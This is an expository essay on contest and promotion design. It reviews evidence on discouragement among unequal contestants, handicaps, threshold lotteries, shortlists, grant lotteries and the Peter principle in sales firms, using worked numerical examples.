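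| Difference in ability | First round | Total effort | Predicted effort | Strong winner | Predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | Separated | 304 | 152 | 52% | 60% |
| Small | Mixed | 322 | 146 | 71% | 74% |
| Large | Separated | 275 | 133 | 62% | 71% |
| Large | Mixed | 247 | 124 | 85% | 92% |

(These figures come from the 2011 discussion paper. A revised version appeared in a journal in 2015.)

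The result for selection is clearer than the result for effort. When differences between players were small, strong players made up 52.4 per cent of winners with separation, barely more than expected by chance, and 70.6 per cent with mixing. This gain of about 18 percentage points was just significant (p = 0.049). The difference in effort in those sessions was the opposite of what the theory predicted, but the predicted difference was only 4 per cent and the observed one could easily have arisen by chance (p = 0.51).

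With large differences, both results are fully consistent with the predicted trade-off, as Höchtl and colleagues say. But they report no significance test for it, and each pairing had a single session of 20 people. The 150 tournaments behind each figure are 30 repetitions by the same group, so the gap of 28 units could reflect who happened to take part.

The breakdown by type of player gives little support to the idea that weak candidates give up. When the differences between players were large, mixing strong and weak players in the first round cut the strong players' average first-round purchase from 72 balls to 35. Weak players bought 11 in both cases. So the lost effort came from strong players easing off, partly because their opponents were weak and partly because the final was now less attractive. But the experiment was not a good test of discouragement, because the theory predicts that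 mixing will reduce a weak player's first-round purchase only from 2 balls to 1. The predicted drop is small because a mixed first round also gives her some hope of an easier final.

Effort was about twice the prediction in every version. In both sets of separated tournaments, the four players together spent an average of about 369 Taler on a prize of 240. They spent less with practice, but even in the last ten rounds of the separated tournament with small differences, they bought 261 balls, against a prediction of 152. Weak players overshot the most relative to the prediction. When they met strong opponents in the first round and the difference was small, they bought 32 balls instead of the predicted 6, which helps explain why strong players won less often than predicted.

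Such overspending is common. Roman Sheremeta, in IZA World of Labor's *The pros and cons of workplace tournaments*, cites a survey of 30 contest experiments in which effort averaged 72 per cent more than predicted, and an experiment in which over 40 per cent of people paid to compete for a prize of zero dollars. If people enjoy winning or misjudge their chances, a weak candidate may keep going even when the prize alone would not justify the effort. Sheremeta nevertheless finds substantial support for discouragement across many kinds of laboratory contest. The formulas probably predict the direction of changes in effort better than its level, and a decision maker should not expect the small differences they predict to show up reliably.

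### Golfers and Tiger Woods

The best-known evidence from outside the laboratory is about how professional golfers play against a single dominant rival, Tiger Woods. The economist Jennifer Brown used every PGA Tour event from 1999 to 2006 to compare golfers' scores in tournaments Woods entered with their scores on the same courses when he stayed away. Kellogg Insight's *Golf Lessons* (2009), which describes an early version of her study, reports that golfers took about 0.8 more strokes over a four-round tournament when Woods was playing. Those with automatic entry to tournaments, who are generally the better players, took nearly one more stroke, and the rest did about as well as usual.

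Two findings support discouragement as the explanation. The effect disappeared when Woods was in a slump, as we would expect if players were responding to their chance of winning. Brown also found no evidence that players were taking more risks and no significant sign of intimidation. But some of the golfers she told about the results said they had been trying too hard.

Brown also estimated that Woods would have won $43.2 million over the period, instead of $48.1 million, if the better players had scored one stroke lower against him. When the study came out in a journal, she put his gain from the effect at nearly $6 million, according to *Tiger Woods' superstar status hobbled the competition* (2011), a University of Chicago news release.

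Woods's effect on other players is hard to isolate because he chose his tournaments and tended to choose hard ones. Babington, Goerg and Kitchens (2017), in *Do Tournaments with Superstars Encourage or Discourage Competition?*, rebuilt the data and found that players ranked in the top 20 averaged 7.6 strokes under par without Woods and only 1.6 under par with him. Most of that six-stroke gap came from differences in players' records on the course, the weather, the prize money and the quality of the field, rather than from discouragement. About 1.1 strokes remained after they corrected for these differences. Because the corrections are so large, a small error in one of them could change the estimate a good deal.

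As Babington and colleagues summarise, Robert Connolly and Richard Rendleman disputed Brown's result in 2014 on two grounds. The result changed when they altered the sample and added tournaments Brown had left out. It also weakened when they accounted for everyone at a tournament playing in the same conditions. If the organisers put the holes in difficult places one day, a hundred scores go up together, and a researcher who treats them as a hundred separate pieces of evidence will be far too confident. Brown had reported in a footnote that a different treatment of this problem gave similar results.

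Babington and colleagues' own estimates show how much the second objection matters. In the larger sample, top-20 players took 1.09 more strokes over a whole tournament when Woods played. The standard error is 0.66 if the errors are linked only within each player's season, and 1.13 if they are linked within each tournament. With the larger standard error, the data are consistent with anything from an improvement of about one stroke to a loss of about three. That range includes both zero and Brown's estimate of 1.36 for these players. The evidence for a first-round effect is somewhat stronger, with an estimate of 0.68 strokes and a standard error of 0.35.

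In an earlier paper, *How Dominant and Intimidating is Tiger Woods* (2008), Connolly and Rendleman found that golfers playing alongside Woods scored 0.46 strokes a round worse than normal, and that his presence may have had a small adverse effect on the whole field. Other researchers, using the tour's nearly random pairings, found no harm from playing beside him. In any case, discouragement in the contest model means that a golfer cuts his effort because he doubts it will be worthwhile, which is different from playing badly because Woods is beside him.

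Babington and colleagues looked for the same effect around the golfer Annika Sörenstam and the skiers Hermann Maier and Lindsey Vonn, who also dominated their sports, but found no reliable effect on top-ranked competitors in any of the three cases. The lowest-ranked men were more likely to finish a downhill race when Maier took part, possibly because they could study his line during the practice runs. The published version, *Do Tournaments With Superstars Encourage or Discourage Competition?* (2020), reached the same overall conclusion. In *All Out All the Time?* (2023), Leeds found that the estimated response to Sörenstam depended heavily on the statistical specification and shrank greatly in comparisons of players on the same course.

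This doesn't rule out discouragement among golfers, which may be hard to detect partly because of how the prize money is divided. The winner of a PGA tournament takes 18 per cent, but second place earns 10.8 per cent and about half the field gets something, so a player who gives up on winning still has good reason to try. An applicant competing for a single scholarship has no lesser prize to aim for. I would expect a stronger effect in her case, but we cannot confirm this from the golf data.

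### Handicaps

The usual remedy for unequal contestants is to hold back the strong ones. Lazear and Rosen (1981), in *Rank-Order Tournaments as Optimum Labor Contracts*, proposed it for the workplace. In their tournament, a worker's output is her effort plus luck, and the worker with the higher output gets a fixed prize W₁ while the other gets W₂. An extra unit of effort changes the result only if the two would otherwise have finished almost level. Each worker therefore keeps going until the cost of another unit equals

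(W₁ − W₂)·g(d),

where d is the gap between their expected outputs and g(d) measures how likely luck is to cancel that gap out. If the two workers are identical, d is zero and, for ordinary bell-shaped luck, g is at its highest. Both then work equally hard and luck alone decides the winner. Lazear and Rosen show that such a tournament can motivate workers as efficiently as paying them for each unit they produce. But it tells the employer nothing about who is better, since nobody is.

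If one worker has a head start of 20 units, and each worker's luck is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 10, g falls to 37 per cent of its peak. If an extra unit of effort becomes more burdensome in proportion to the effort already made, both workers make 37 per cent of the effort they would make against an equal, and the stronger one wins 92 per cent of the time. Taking 20 units off her output before comparing the two restores the full effort of both because it makes the contest even, but it also cuts her chance of winning to 50 per cent. Lazear and Rosen conclude that, if ability is known in advance, handicaps can let workers of all abilities compete efficiently in the same organisation.

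A handicap has the same effect when shares of effort decide the contest. In the earlier example, with two pairs of strong against weak candidates and prizes of 100, the handicap would count each unit of the weak candidate's effort as more than one ticket.

| Tickets per unit of weak effort | Total effort | Strong winners, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no handicap) | 57.1 | 1.43 |
| 1.5 | 65.6 | 1.25 |
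| 2 | 69.1 | 1.11 |
| 2.5 (full handicap) | 70.0 | 1.00 |

The full handicap produces the same total effort and the same average number of strong winners as matching like against like. This fits Höchtl and colleagues' remark that separating strong and weak workers indirectly handicaps the strong, who then have a harder route to the final. They also argue that anything that restores effort among unequal contestants will make selection worse. That claim is too broad if it includes raising the prize, but it holds for handicaps of this kind.

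The table also suggests that a decision maker who cares about both aims should stop short of the full handicap. Counting weak effort one and a half times recovers two-thirds of the lost effort, with about two-fifths of the full handicap's loss in selection. The last step, from 2 to 2.5, adds less than one unit of effort and loses a further 0.11 strong winners. IZA World of Labor recommends handicaps to prevent discouragement, and also says that tournaments can both motivate workers and match them to suitable jobs. Both claims may be fair when the alternative is a fixed wage, but the more an employer levels the contest, the less it helps her match workers to jobs.

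The condition that ability is known in advance is demanding. An employer who knew exactly who was strong could promote those people without a contest, though nobody would then have a reason to work for the promotion. An employer who is unsure will handicap some of the wrong people, and candidates have a reason to keep her unsure. In the example, a strong candidate can expect to gain 51, net of her effort, without a handicap but only 25 with the full handicap. If the employer bases handicaps on past results, a strong candidate who expects this has a reason to do badly beforehand.

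## When ranking candidates more accurately lowers total effort

Stronger rivals discouraged the weak candidates in the last section, but equally good candidates can also give up if the decision maker ranks them accurately enough. *Optimal Large-Contest Design* (Valvassori Bolgè, 2026) studies this problem in large contests such as university admission and research funding. The two most important rules are a top-only rule, which gives every place to the highest-ranked candidates, and a threshold lottery, which draws the winners at random from everyone who passes a set bar. The lottery gets more total effort than the top-only rule when candidates are identical, the decision maker can see their effort exactly, and each extra unit of effort is harder to make than the last.

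The model has very many candidates and places for a share k of them. A place is worth V to each candidate and effort x lowers her payoff by c(x), so she weighs V times her chance of a place against c(x). Suppose that V is 1, k is 10 per cent and c(x) is x².

### A tenth working flat out, or everyone working less

Under the top-only rule, nobody will exert more effort than 1, because a place isn't worth more than that. But the candidates cannot all settle at some lower level. If everyone chose 0.2, each would have a 10 per cent chance of a place and expect to gain 0.06, which is 0.1 for the chance of a place minus 0.04 for the effort. A candidate who chose 0.21 would outrank the others, win for certain and gain about 0.96. Since everyone can see this, the effort needed to win rises until it reaches 1.

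They cannot all stay at 1 either, because a 10 per cent chance of a place is not worth an effort of 1. So a tenth of the candidates exert effort 1 and the rest exert none, for an average of 0.1. This is an equilibrium because nobody can do better by changing. A candidate at 1 exerts exactly as much effort as her place is worth and would lose it if she did any less, while a candidate at 0 would gain nothing by raising her effort to 1.

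Now suppose the decision maker sets a bar at √0.1, or about 0.316, and draws the winners at random from everyone who reaches it. If everyone reaches it, a candidate at the bar has a 10 per cent chance of a place, which is worth 0.1 to her, and her effort also costs 0.1. More effort would not improve her chance, and less would reduce it to zero. She would do equally well by making no effort, but if some candidates did that, the chance for the others would rise above 10 per cent and those who had dropped out would gain by reaching the bar. Everyone therefore reaches the bar but nobody reaches 1, and average effort is 0.316.

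There is one place worth 1 for every ten candidates, and under both rules those ten together spend its full value competing for it. Under the top-only rule, one candidate spends it all and produces one unit of effort. Under the lottery, ten candidates spend 0.1 each and produce 3.16 units in total, because effort x costs x², so each increase in effort costs more than the last. If effort x cost x instead, spending 1 would produce one unit in total under either rule.

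The decision maker can also set the bar at a different level. If it is above 0.316, candidates drop out until the chance of a place is just high enough to make competing worthwhile for those who remain.

| Bar | Candidates who reach it | Their chance of a place | Average effort, all candidates | Average effort, winners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.200 | 100% | 10% | 0.200 | 0.200 |
| 0.316 | 100% | 10% | 0.316 | 0.316 |
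| 0.500 | 40% | 25% | 0.200 | 0.500 |
| 0.707 | 20% | 50% | 0.141 | 0.707 |
| 1.000 | 10% | 100% | 0.100 | 1.000 |

With the bar at 1, the lottery has no effect and the result is the same as under the top-only rule. Finding the best bar requires knowing how burdensome candidates find effort and how much they value a place. A decision maker who guesses wrong and sets the bar at 0.2 or 0.5 loses more than a third of the achievable effort, but still gets twice as much as under the top-only rule.

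### What the decision maker counts

The last two columns of the table reach their highest values in different rows. A decision maker who wants the most total effort should set the bar at 0.316, while one who cares only about how hard the winners worked should use the top-only rule. Valvassori Bolgè gives the example of a private foundation that pays for graduate study and has a stake in the future success of the students it funds, but not necessarily in that of the other applicants. Moving from the top-only rule to the lottery would serve such a foundation badly, because the average effort of its winners would fall from 1 to 0.316.

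A decision maker may also want winners to work hard only up to a point, perhaps because she thinks cramming beyond it is wasteful. If her ideal effort is 0.5, a lottery with the bar at 0.5 gets exactly that effort from every winner.

Even a decision maker who values every candidate's effort may prefer the top-only rule if exceptional effort is worth much more to her than ordinary effort. Suppose effort x is worth x³ to her, as it might be in a field where one outstanding result matters more than many adequate ones. The average value is then 0.1 under the top-only rule and only 0.032 under the lottery. If effort is worth x², the rules tie. The better rule depends on whether the value of effort rises faster or more slowly than its cost, so the lottery can produce more total effort and still be worse for some goals that count the losers' effort.

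### Why precise measurement favours the lottery

Real decision makers see exam marks and reviewers' scores, which depend partly on luck. Valvassori Bolgè models this luck using a framework from *The Limits of Meritocracy* (Morgan, Tumlinson and Várdy, 2018). A candidate's measured performance is her effort multiplied by a random factor, and σ is the standard deviation of the logarithm of that factor. When σ is 0.4, a candidate who is lucky by one standard deviation appears to have put in about 50 per cent more effort than she did.

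The lottery gets the most total effort when σ is below a cut-off, and the top-only rule does so above it. The cut-off is

V·f(z) / c′.

Here z is the amount of luck, in standard deviations, that only a share k of candidates exceed. The height of the luck distribution at that point, f(z), measures how many candidates are close enough to the margin for a little more effort to matter. The rate at which cost rises with proportional increases in effort is c′, measured at the effort that costs kV. In the example, if luck is normally distributed, z is 1.28 and f(z) is 0.1755. An effort of 0.316 costs 0.1, and working 1 per cent harder raises that cost by about 2 per cent, or 0.002, so c′ is 0.2. The cut-off is therefore 0.1755/0.2, or about 0.88.

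| σ | Candidates who try under the top-only rule | Their effort | Average effort, top-only | Average effort, best rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.32 (lottery) |
| 0.4 | 20% | 0.71 | 0.14 | 0.32 (lottery) |
| 0.6 | 36% | 0.53 | 0.19 | 0.32 (lottery) |
| 0.88 | 100% | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.32 (top-only) |
| 1.5 | 100% | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.24 (top-only) |

When measurement is precise, a candidate who does slightly more than her rivals is almost sure to rank above them. This gives candidates such a strong incentive to outdo each other that the effort needed to win rises until most of them drop out. The lottery weakens that incentive. At σ = 0.4, the best rule sets a bar that a candidate with an effort of 0.316 passes about half the time, and then randomly gives places to one in five of those who pass, which makes trying worthwhile for everyone.

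When measurement is very noisy, by contrast, extra effort hardly improves a candidate's chances, and a lottery would make this worse. At σ = 1.5, if the decision maker picks half of the top fifth at random instead of taking the top tenth, each candidate's effort falls from 0.242 to 0.216. Valvassori Bolgè writes that the top-only rule leaves some candidates out in this noisy case, but in the theorem everyone takes part and works less than the decision maker would like.

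These results go against a common argument for lotteries, that assessors cannot tell good candidates from slightly better ones. If they cannot, much of the outcome already depends on luck, and adding a lottery gives candidates even less reason to work.

### How accurate a ranking should be

Morgan and colleagues keep the top-only rule and let the decision maker choose how accurately she measures performance. Their main result is that, with identical candidates and rising marginal costs, perfect accuracy is never best for total output, even if it is free. In the worked example, the best σ is again 0.88. With any less luck, some candidates drop out and the rest do not add enough output to make up for it, so the decision maker loses. The candidates do not gain from the extra accuracy either, because competition has already reduced their expected gain to zero.

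The best level of accuracy depends on how many candidates can win. With costs of x² and normally distributed luck, the best σ is 0.88 when a tenth of candidates get places, 0.40 when half do and 0.10 when nine-tenths do. When very few can win, some luck is needed to keep the others from giving up, but when nearly everyone passes, candidates can get by with very little effort unless the decision maker reliably catches those who fall short.

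The shape of the cost function matters as much here as it did for the lottery. If marginal cost is constant, total output is the same at every level of accuracy beyond the point where candidates start to drop out. If marginal cost falls, perfect accuracy is best. Morgan and colleagues find that perfect accuracy is also best when only the winners' output counts, as in an architectural competition where the client builds one design. They also obtain the main result for contests between only two people.

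When candidates differ in ability, more accurate ranking makes those near the margin work harder, but some of the weakest drop out. Candidates well above or below the margin also have less reason to try, because of the complacency and discouragement described earlier. Morgan and colleagues work through an example in which half of the candidates win and one parameter sets how quickly costs fall as ability rises.

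- At 1, the candidates are nearly equal and the earlier result holds. Output is highest at the level of accuracy where people are just about to drop out.
- At 4, perfect accuracy is best. The first to drop out are the weakest, who were producing little, and the extra work from the others more than replaces it.
- At 10, some luck is again better than none, because of what happens among the strongest candidates. When measurement is noisy, they do more than they need to, as insurance against a bad day. When it is perfect, they can do exactly enough to pass.

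Morgan and colleagues prove that perfect accuracy is not best when candidates are nearly identical and have rising marginal costs, or when candidates are sufficiently unequal. They show by example that it can be best between these extremes, but the example gives no general way to tell whether a particular group of employees or students falls in that range.

Morgan and colleagues suggest that a firm whose rigorous hiring leaves it with fairly similar staff may benefit from ignoring some detailed performance data. Some firms do promise not to use such data in rankings, but this is weak evidence for the model because, as the researchers note, firms may have other reasons, such as worrying that employees will neglect whatever the data leave out. The researchers also discuss the weighted lottery that Dutch universities have used for oversubscribed courses, in which better school grades raise an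 applicant's chance of a place without guaranteeing it. They think the lottery may make pupils more studious, but they infer this from their model and did not measure it.

### When candidates start from different places

Augias and Perez-Richet (2023), in *Non-Market Allocation Mechanisms*, seem to reach the opposite conclusion. They find that a pass-fail rule, which accepts everyone above a bar and nobody below it, is better than any rule with a random element. Their result takes incentives into account, because candidates in the model can invest in the characteristic that the decision maker values.

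Each candidate has a baseline, and the effort needed to raise it grows with the square of the increase. As in the model of Shrivastava and colleagues, a pass-fail rule motivates only candidates a little below the bar to improve. A rule under which the chance of acceptance kept rising above the bar would give the strongest candidates a reason to improve. But it would also reject some people who had made the effort, and fewer people would try to reach the bar because their chance of acceptance there would be lower. Augias and Perez-Richet prove that these losses outweigh the gain if higher baselines are no more common than lower ones across the relevant range.

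The conclusion differs mainly because of the decision maker's goal. She counts the final characteristics of the people she selects and gives no weight to anyone else's improvement. Both Valvassori Bolgè and Morgan and colleagues also reject randomness when only the winners matter and more effort is always better, so the three papers agree for that goal.

Differences in baselines can also make a lottery worse, even for total improvement. Suppose that there are places for half the candidates, a place is worth 1 unit of effort, and improving by d takes d² units. If baselines are spread evenly from 0 to 4, the pass-fail bar that fills the places is 3. Candidates between 2 and 3 raise themselves to 3, and those above 3 get in without improving. A threshold lottery that gave everyone above its bar a 64 per cent chance would need a bar of about 1.68 to fill the same places. Since a 64 per cent chance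 is worth only 0.64 units, nobody would improve by more than 0.8 to reach that bar.

| Baselines | Rule | Average improvement, all candidates | Average outcome, selected candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | Pass-fail, bar at 3 | 0.125 | 3.25 |
| 0 to 4 | Lottery, 64% chance above 1.68 | 0.080 | 2.54 |
| 0 to 0.2 | Pass-fail, bar at 1.1 | 0.475 | 1.10 |
| 0 to 0.2 | Lottery, 50% chance above 0.71 | 0.607 | 0.71 |

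When baselines are widely spread, the lottery produces less total improvement and weaker winners. Only a minority of candidates are close enough to any bar to respond to it, and lowering their chance of a place reduces how much they are willing to improve. If baselines run only from 0 to 0.2, the candidates are almost identical and the lottery again produces more total improvement, though its winners are still weaker. A decision maker therefore needs to know how far apart candidates start, compared with how much they are willing to improve. A lottery that suits finalists with similar records could do harm in an open competition.

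Valvassori Bolgè also allows candidates' costs to differ. The best rule may then need several bars, with the chance of a place rising at each one, and can have up to one more step than there are types of candidate. The single-bar lottery is best for identical candidates, but the paper does not show that it remains best for a mixed group.

### Shortlists

A decision maker who can judge ability in advance can also let only the strongest candidates compete. *Optimal Contest Design with Entry Restriction* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) models an organiser who ranks everyone by ability, admits the top few to a final and divides a fixed prize budget among them. To get the highest single effort, she should admit two finalists and offer one prize. To get the most total effort, she should offer equal prizes to all finalists but one, and admit a fixed proportion of the field that depends on how ability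 is distributed. In large fields, that proportion never exceeds about 31.6 per cent (its similarity to the bar of 0.316 is a coincidence).

The two goals lead to different designs because each extra finalist contributes some effort but lowers the strongest contestant's chance of winning, so she works less hard. When there is one fewer prize than finalists, every finalist works to avoid coming last.

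The result for total effort depends on what the finalists know. *When Everyone Can Submit* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses much the same model but gives different advice for when the organiser announces the cut-off score, meaning the ability of the best person she excluded. One prize is then best for both goals. A finalist just above the announced cut-off knows that she is probably the weakest person left, so a prize for everyone but the last gives her little reason to work. When she doesn't know the cut-off, she may hope that someone weaker also got in.

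Announcing the cut-off also makes shortlisting much less effective. In the 2025 paper, shortlisting raises total effort, relative to a contest open to all, in proportion to the size of the field. In the 2026 paper, the number of finalists makes no difference to total effort. The best single performance still improves. In large fields, it averages half of the highest possible ability with no shortlist, three-fifths with three finalists, and two-thirds with two, so even a shortlist of two improves it by only a third. The 2026 paper also notes that earlier shortlist models, including the one from 2025, often lack a guarantee that an equilibrium exists, which is a good reason to put less trust in the advice about many equal prizes.

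The results for total effort in both papers assume that each unit of effort is as hard for a contestant as the last. Under the same assumption, the top-only rule and the threshold lottery tie, and Morgan and colleagues find that extra accuracy does no harm. Concentrating the work on a few people wastes nothing if their last hour is no harder than their first. If each unit were harder than the last, a very short shortlist would probably reduce total effort, but Liu and colleagues leave that case for future research.

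These models also treat ability as fixed before the contest begins. If the organiser judges ability from past results, as many platforms do, people will work to improve those results so that they get onto the shortlist. The organiser then has to design both the competition for the shortlist and the contest that follows, and the models cover only the contest that follows.

### Lotteries for research grants

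Research funders already use rules of this kind. The Swiss National Science Foundation funds proposals above a line, rejects those below it, and may draw lots if several fall on the line. Because the lottery only breaks ties, applicants have almost as much reason to outrank their rivals as under a top-only rule.

The British Academy goes further with its Small Research Grants of up to £10,000. Since 2022, its Fellows have checked whether each application meets a quality threshold, and a random draw among those that do has decided which are funded. According to the Academy's *Partial randomisation trial extended after diversity of applicants and award holders increases* (2025), about 60 per cent of applicants pass the threshold. In the 2025–26 round, the Academy made 244 awards from over 1,200 applications, a success rate of 19 per cent. If 60 per cent passed in that round too, each applicant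 in the draw had roughly a one in three chance of an award.

The number of applicants rose by about 70 per cent after the change, from around 600 to over 1,100. The model predicts such a rise if the old system had kept people away. But the rise is not good evidence that total effort increased, because nobody has reported how much work went into each application. The Academy also wanted the new process to take applicants less time, and a shorter process could have attracted more of them even without the lottery.

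The Academy's stated reasons for trying the lottery were simplicity, transparency, a lighter load for assessors and less room for unconscious bias. None of these aims depends on the lottery making people work harder, so the trial can achieve them even if Valvassori Bolgè's model is wrong about effort.

A funder that wants less work from applicants can hold the lottery earlier. Times Higher Education's *Adding lottery to funding process ‘improves women’s success rates’* (2025) describes a study of a German funding line that held one before peer review. The researchers say this can cut costs and make applying less laborious. In the worked example, if the funder first drew four of every ten candidates, told the other six to stop and kept the bar at 0.316, average effort would fall from 0.316 to 0.126. That reduction is useful if the effort would have gone into paperwork, but harmful if it would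 have improved the research.

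## Promotions at work and the difficulty of promising to reward effort

A funder that has promised a lottery may be tempted to pick the best applications instead once they are in, but it would struggle to do so unnoticed if the draw is public. A firm that has promised to promote its best performer faces a similar temptation and can give in more easily. Before the work is done, the firm wants everyone to believe that the best performer will get the job. Afterwards, it already has the output and would rather promote whoever has the most potential for the next job. Workers can foresee this, so the promise motivates them less. Economists call such a plan time-inconsistent, because the firm will want to abandon it later even if nothing unexpected happens.

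A contract could make the firm keep its promise if a court could check who had performed best. In many jobs, however, the people involved can see how well someone has done but could not prove it to an outsider. Ishida (2012), in *Promotion without Commitment*, models a firm in this position, and adds that firms very rarely write promotion rules clear enough to settle every case in advance.

### Two workers and a choice of task

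Suppose two workers compete for one promotion. Each has an ability between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely, known only to her. Each chooses between an easy task, which produces 0.6 whoever does it, and a difficult task, which produces an amount equal to her ability. Total output is highest if workers with an ability above 0.6 take the difficult task and the rest take the easy one.

The firm can get this result by promising to promote whoever produces more, if the workers believe the promise. A worker with an ability of 0.55 would then choose the easy task, because she would produce less on the difficult one and could not win the promotion with it.

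But the firm wants an able manager, and output on the easy task reveals little about ability. If everyone with ability below 0.6 takes the easy task, the average ability of workers on that task is 0.3. The worker with ability 0.55 could switch to the difficult task, produce slightly less than a colleague on the easy one, and still look like the better candidate. She expects the firm to break its promise and promote her, so she switches.

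Other workers reason in the same way, and the bar for taking the difficult task falls to some level t. A worker exactly at t who takes the difficult task produces t and wins whenever her colleague's ability is below t, which has probability t. If she takes the easy task, she produces 0.6 and wins only if her colleague has also taken it and a coin toss goes her way, which has probability t/2. Let b be the value of promotion to her, measured in the output that would earn her the same amount. She is indifferent between the tasks when

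t + bt = 0.6 + bt/2, which gives t = 0.6/(1 + b/2).

If b is 1, t is 0.4. Workers between 0.4 and 0.6 take a task that is too hard for them, and in 16 per cent of pairs the firm promotes the worker who produced less.

| Arrangement | Who takes the difficult task | Average output per worker | Average ability of the person promoted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binding promise to promote the higher output | Ability above 0.6 | 0.680 | 0.631 |
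| No binding promise, b = 1 | Ability above 0.4 | 0.660 | 0.656 |
| No binding promise, b = 4 | Ability above 0.2 | 0.600 | 0.665 |
| Firm orders everyone to do the easy task | Nobody | 0.600 | 0.500 |

The firm does benefit from being unable to keep its promise, because more workers reveal their ability by trying the difficult task. With b at 1, the two workers together produce 0.04 less, but the promoted worker's ability is 0.025 higher. The firm and its workers would gain overall if each unit of ability were worth more than about 1.6 units of output in the senior job. Ishida accounts for this benefit and shows that too many workers still take the difficult task when they value promotion enough relative to the firm's gain from an able manager.

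A firm can stop the distortion by telling everyone to do the easy task, but it then has to choose its manager blindly. When b is 1, this is clearly worse in the table than having no binding promise. By the time b reaches 4, letting workers choose no longer produces more output. Beyond that point it produces less output but a better manager, and the firm has to weigh one against the other.

The workers here do the wrong work, rather than too little of it, because they want to look promising. When Ishida also lets workers choose how hard to work, larger rewards bring more effort but push more people onto tasks that are too hard for them. The problem nearly disappears in a large group. With ten workers competing for the same promotion and b still at 1, the bar is 0.59, because a worker near it has so little chance of winning that she concentrates on her output.

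### The best salesperson as manager

If firms generally gave in to this temptation, we would expect them to pass over strong performers for people with more potential as managers. In sales, firms seem to do the opposite. This tendency has been called the Peter principle since 1969, when Laurence Peter and Raymond Hull claimed in a satirical book that "every employee tends to rise to his level of incompetence". Benson, Li and Shue (2019), in *Promotions and the Peter Principle*, define it more narrowly as promoting people who excel in their current job at the expense of those who would make the best managers.

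They obtained records from a company whose software tracks sales and calculates pay. The records cover 38,843 sales workers at 131 American firms between 2005 and 2011, of whom 1,553 became managers. A worker with twice the sales of an otherwise similar colleague had a monthly chance of promotion about 0.07 percentage points higher, roughly a third of the average chance of 0.23 per cent. Being the top seller in a team added another 0.66 points.

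Benson and colleagues judged the new managers by how workers' sales changed when the workers moved from one manager to another, so a manager gets no credit for inheriting a strong team. Subordinates sold about 6 per cent less, on average, under managers who had sold twice as much before promotion. This estimate is significant only at the 10 per cent level. Among managers who took over a team other than their own, it is slightly larger and significant at the 5 per cent level.

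The comparison could still mislead, because it includes only people who were promoted. A firm may promote a weak seller only when she has an obvious talent for management, in which case the weak sellers it passed over might have been bad managers. Benson and colleagues therefore focused on borderline cases, meaning people who were promoted in a month when their firm promoted many others but who would probably have missed out in a quieter month. Among these, the weakest third of sellers made the best managers and the strongest third made the worst (p = 0.004 for the differences between the three groups).

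The size of that gap is hard to believe. Taken literally, it implies that the same subordinates would sell about three times as much under a borderline manager from the weakest third as under one from the strongest third. The estimate for the weakest third is also very imprecise. The ranking of the groups is better supported than the size of the differences between them, and the ranking is enough to show that these firms set a lower standard of management potential for their top sellers.

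Better past sales predicted worse management, which a lucky streak would not explain. If firms promoted people after an unusually good year, we would expect their performance to slip afterwards, but the best sellers could still be the best managers available. Benson and colleagues also found no sign that former top sellers made up for their weaker management by bringing in more sales themselves or by keeping good staff.

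To estimate the total cost, they predicted how each promoted worker's teammates would have done as manager. Promoting the teammate with the best prediction would have raised subordinates' sales by about 30 per cent. Even the average teammate who missed out was predicted to do better than the person promoted. These estimates depend on a statistical model of management potential and leave out any effort lost if workers no longer expected good sales to bring promotion.

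### A mistake or a price

The 30 per cent could result from firms mistaking high sales for management talent, since sales figures are clear and always available while management talent is harder to see. Benson and colleagues found a possible sign of such talent that firms were overlooking. Workers who shared credit for sales with more colleagues were less likely to become managers, but those who were promoted appeared to manage better. The difference in how well they managed was no longer statistically significant when the researchers compared borderline cases.

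Firms may also have a good reason to ignore that clue. If sharing credit led to promotion, workers could share credit for a sale with colleagues who had done nothing for it. Such gaming would soon make the record of collaboration less useful. Sales revenue is harder to fake and closer to what the firm wants.

On the other reading, firms know that they are getting worse managers and accept this to motivate everyone in the lower job. Two patterns fit this reading. Firms with larger teams, where a bad manager does more damage, gave sales less weight in promotion. So did firms that paid more of their wages as commission and bonuses, which had less need to use promotion as a reward. But both patterns come from comparing different firms, and firms with large teams may simply be better at choosing managers.

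A firm that passes over its top sellers may also lose them. Benson and colleagues compared workers with the same sales and the same rank in their team, some of whom had outsold the colleague who was promoted. Those who had were 23 percentage points less likely to be with the firm a year later. Their sales also fell more in the first three months, though among those who stayed the difference had faded by six months. The risk of such losses gives a firm a reason to keep its promise after the work is done, a reason missing from Ishida's model. But Benson and colleagues could not see who had turned down a promotion, and a firm may pass over someone because it knows she is about to leave.

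The study did not measure how much harder people worked because they hoped for promotion, so we cannot tell from it whether the extra effort made up for what was lost. Benson and colleagues treat 30 per cent as the least that the incentive would have to be worth, which seems a lot. Even if the association held in every month of the year, an ordinary worker who doubled her sales would raise her chance of promotion that year by less than one percentage point. Becoming the top seller in her team could raise it by up to eight. The prospect of promotion probably motivates the few people competing for first place in a team much more than it motivates everyone else. Sales workers also already earn commission on what they sell.

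### When the top posts are out of reach

If the hope of promotion makes people work harder, those who cannot be promoted should work less hard. *The Glittering Prizes* (Bertrand, Burgess and colleagues, 2019) tests this in the Indian Administrative Service, whose officers run the main government departments. Officers enter through a competitive examination, earn no performance pay and almost never lose their jobs. The top pay scale requires at least 30 years of service. Until 1998 officers retired at 58, so anyone who joined at 28 or later had to retire by the time they qualified for it.

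In the simple model that Bertrand and colleagues use, a junior officer's best level of effort is

πw/c,

where w is the value of the senior post, π is the amount by which one more unit of output raises the chance of getting it, and c measures how quickly effort becomes burdensome. For an officer who joined too late, π is zero and so is the extra effort. But late entrants may also differ in ability, so a gap in performance does not by itself show that incentives caused it.

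The output of a senior civil servant is hard to measure, so in 2012 and 2013 the researchers asked politicians, journalists, business representatives, civil society leaders and other officials in 14 states to rate the effectiveness of officers they knew on a scale from 1 to 5. They collected 17,753 ratings of 1,472 officers. Among those who had joined before 1998, an officer who entered at 30 scored about 0.1 points lower than one who entered at 22. The gap is about 3 per cent of the average rating, which is small for officers who had lost any chance of the top posts.

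A 1998 reform helps separate the effect of incentives from that of ability. The government raised the retirement age to 60, which gave people who joined at 28 or 29 a chance of reaching the top scale but still excluded those who joined at 30 or later. Among officers recruited from 1998 onwards, the effectiveness ratings of the 28- and 29-year-old entrants improved by 0.34 points relative to younger entrants.

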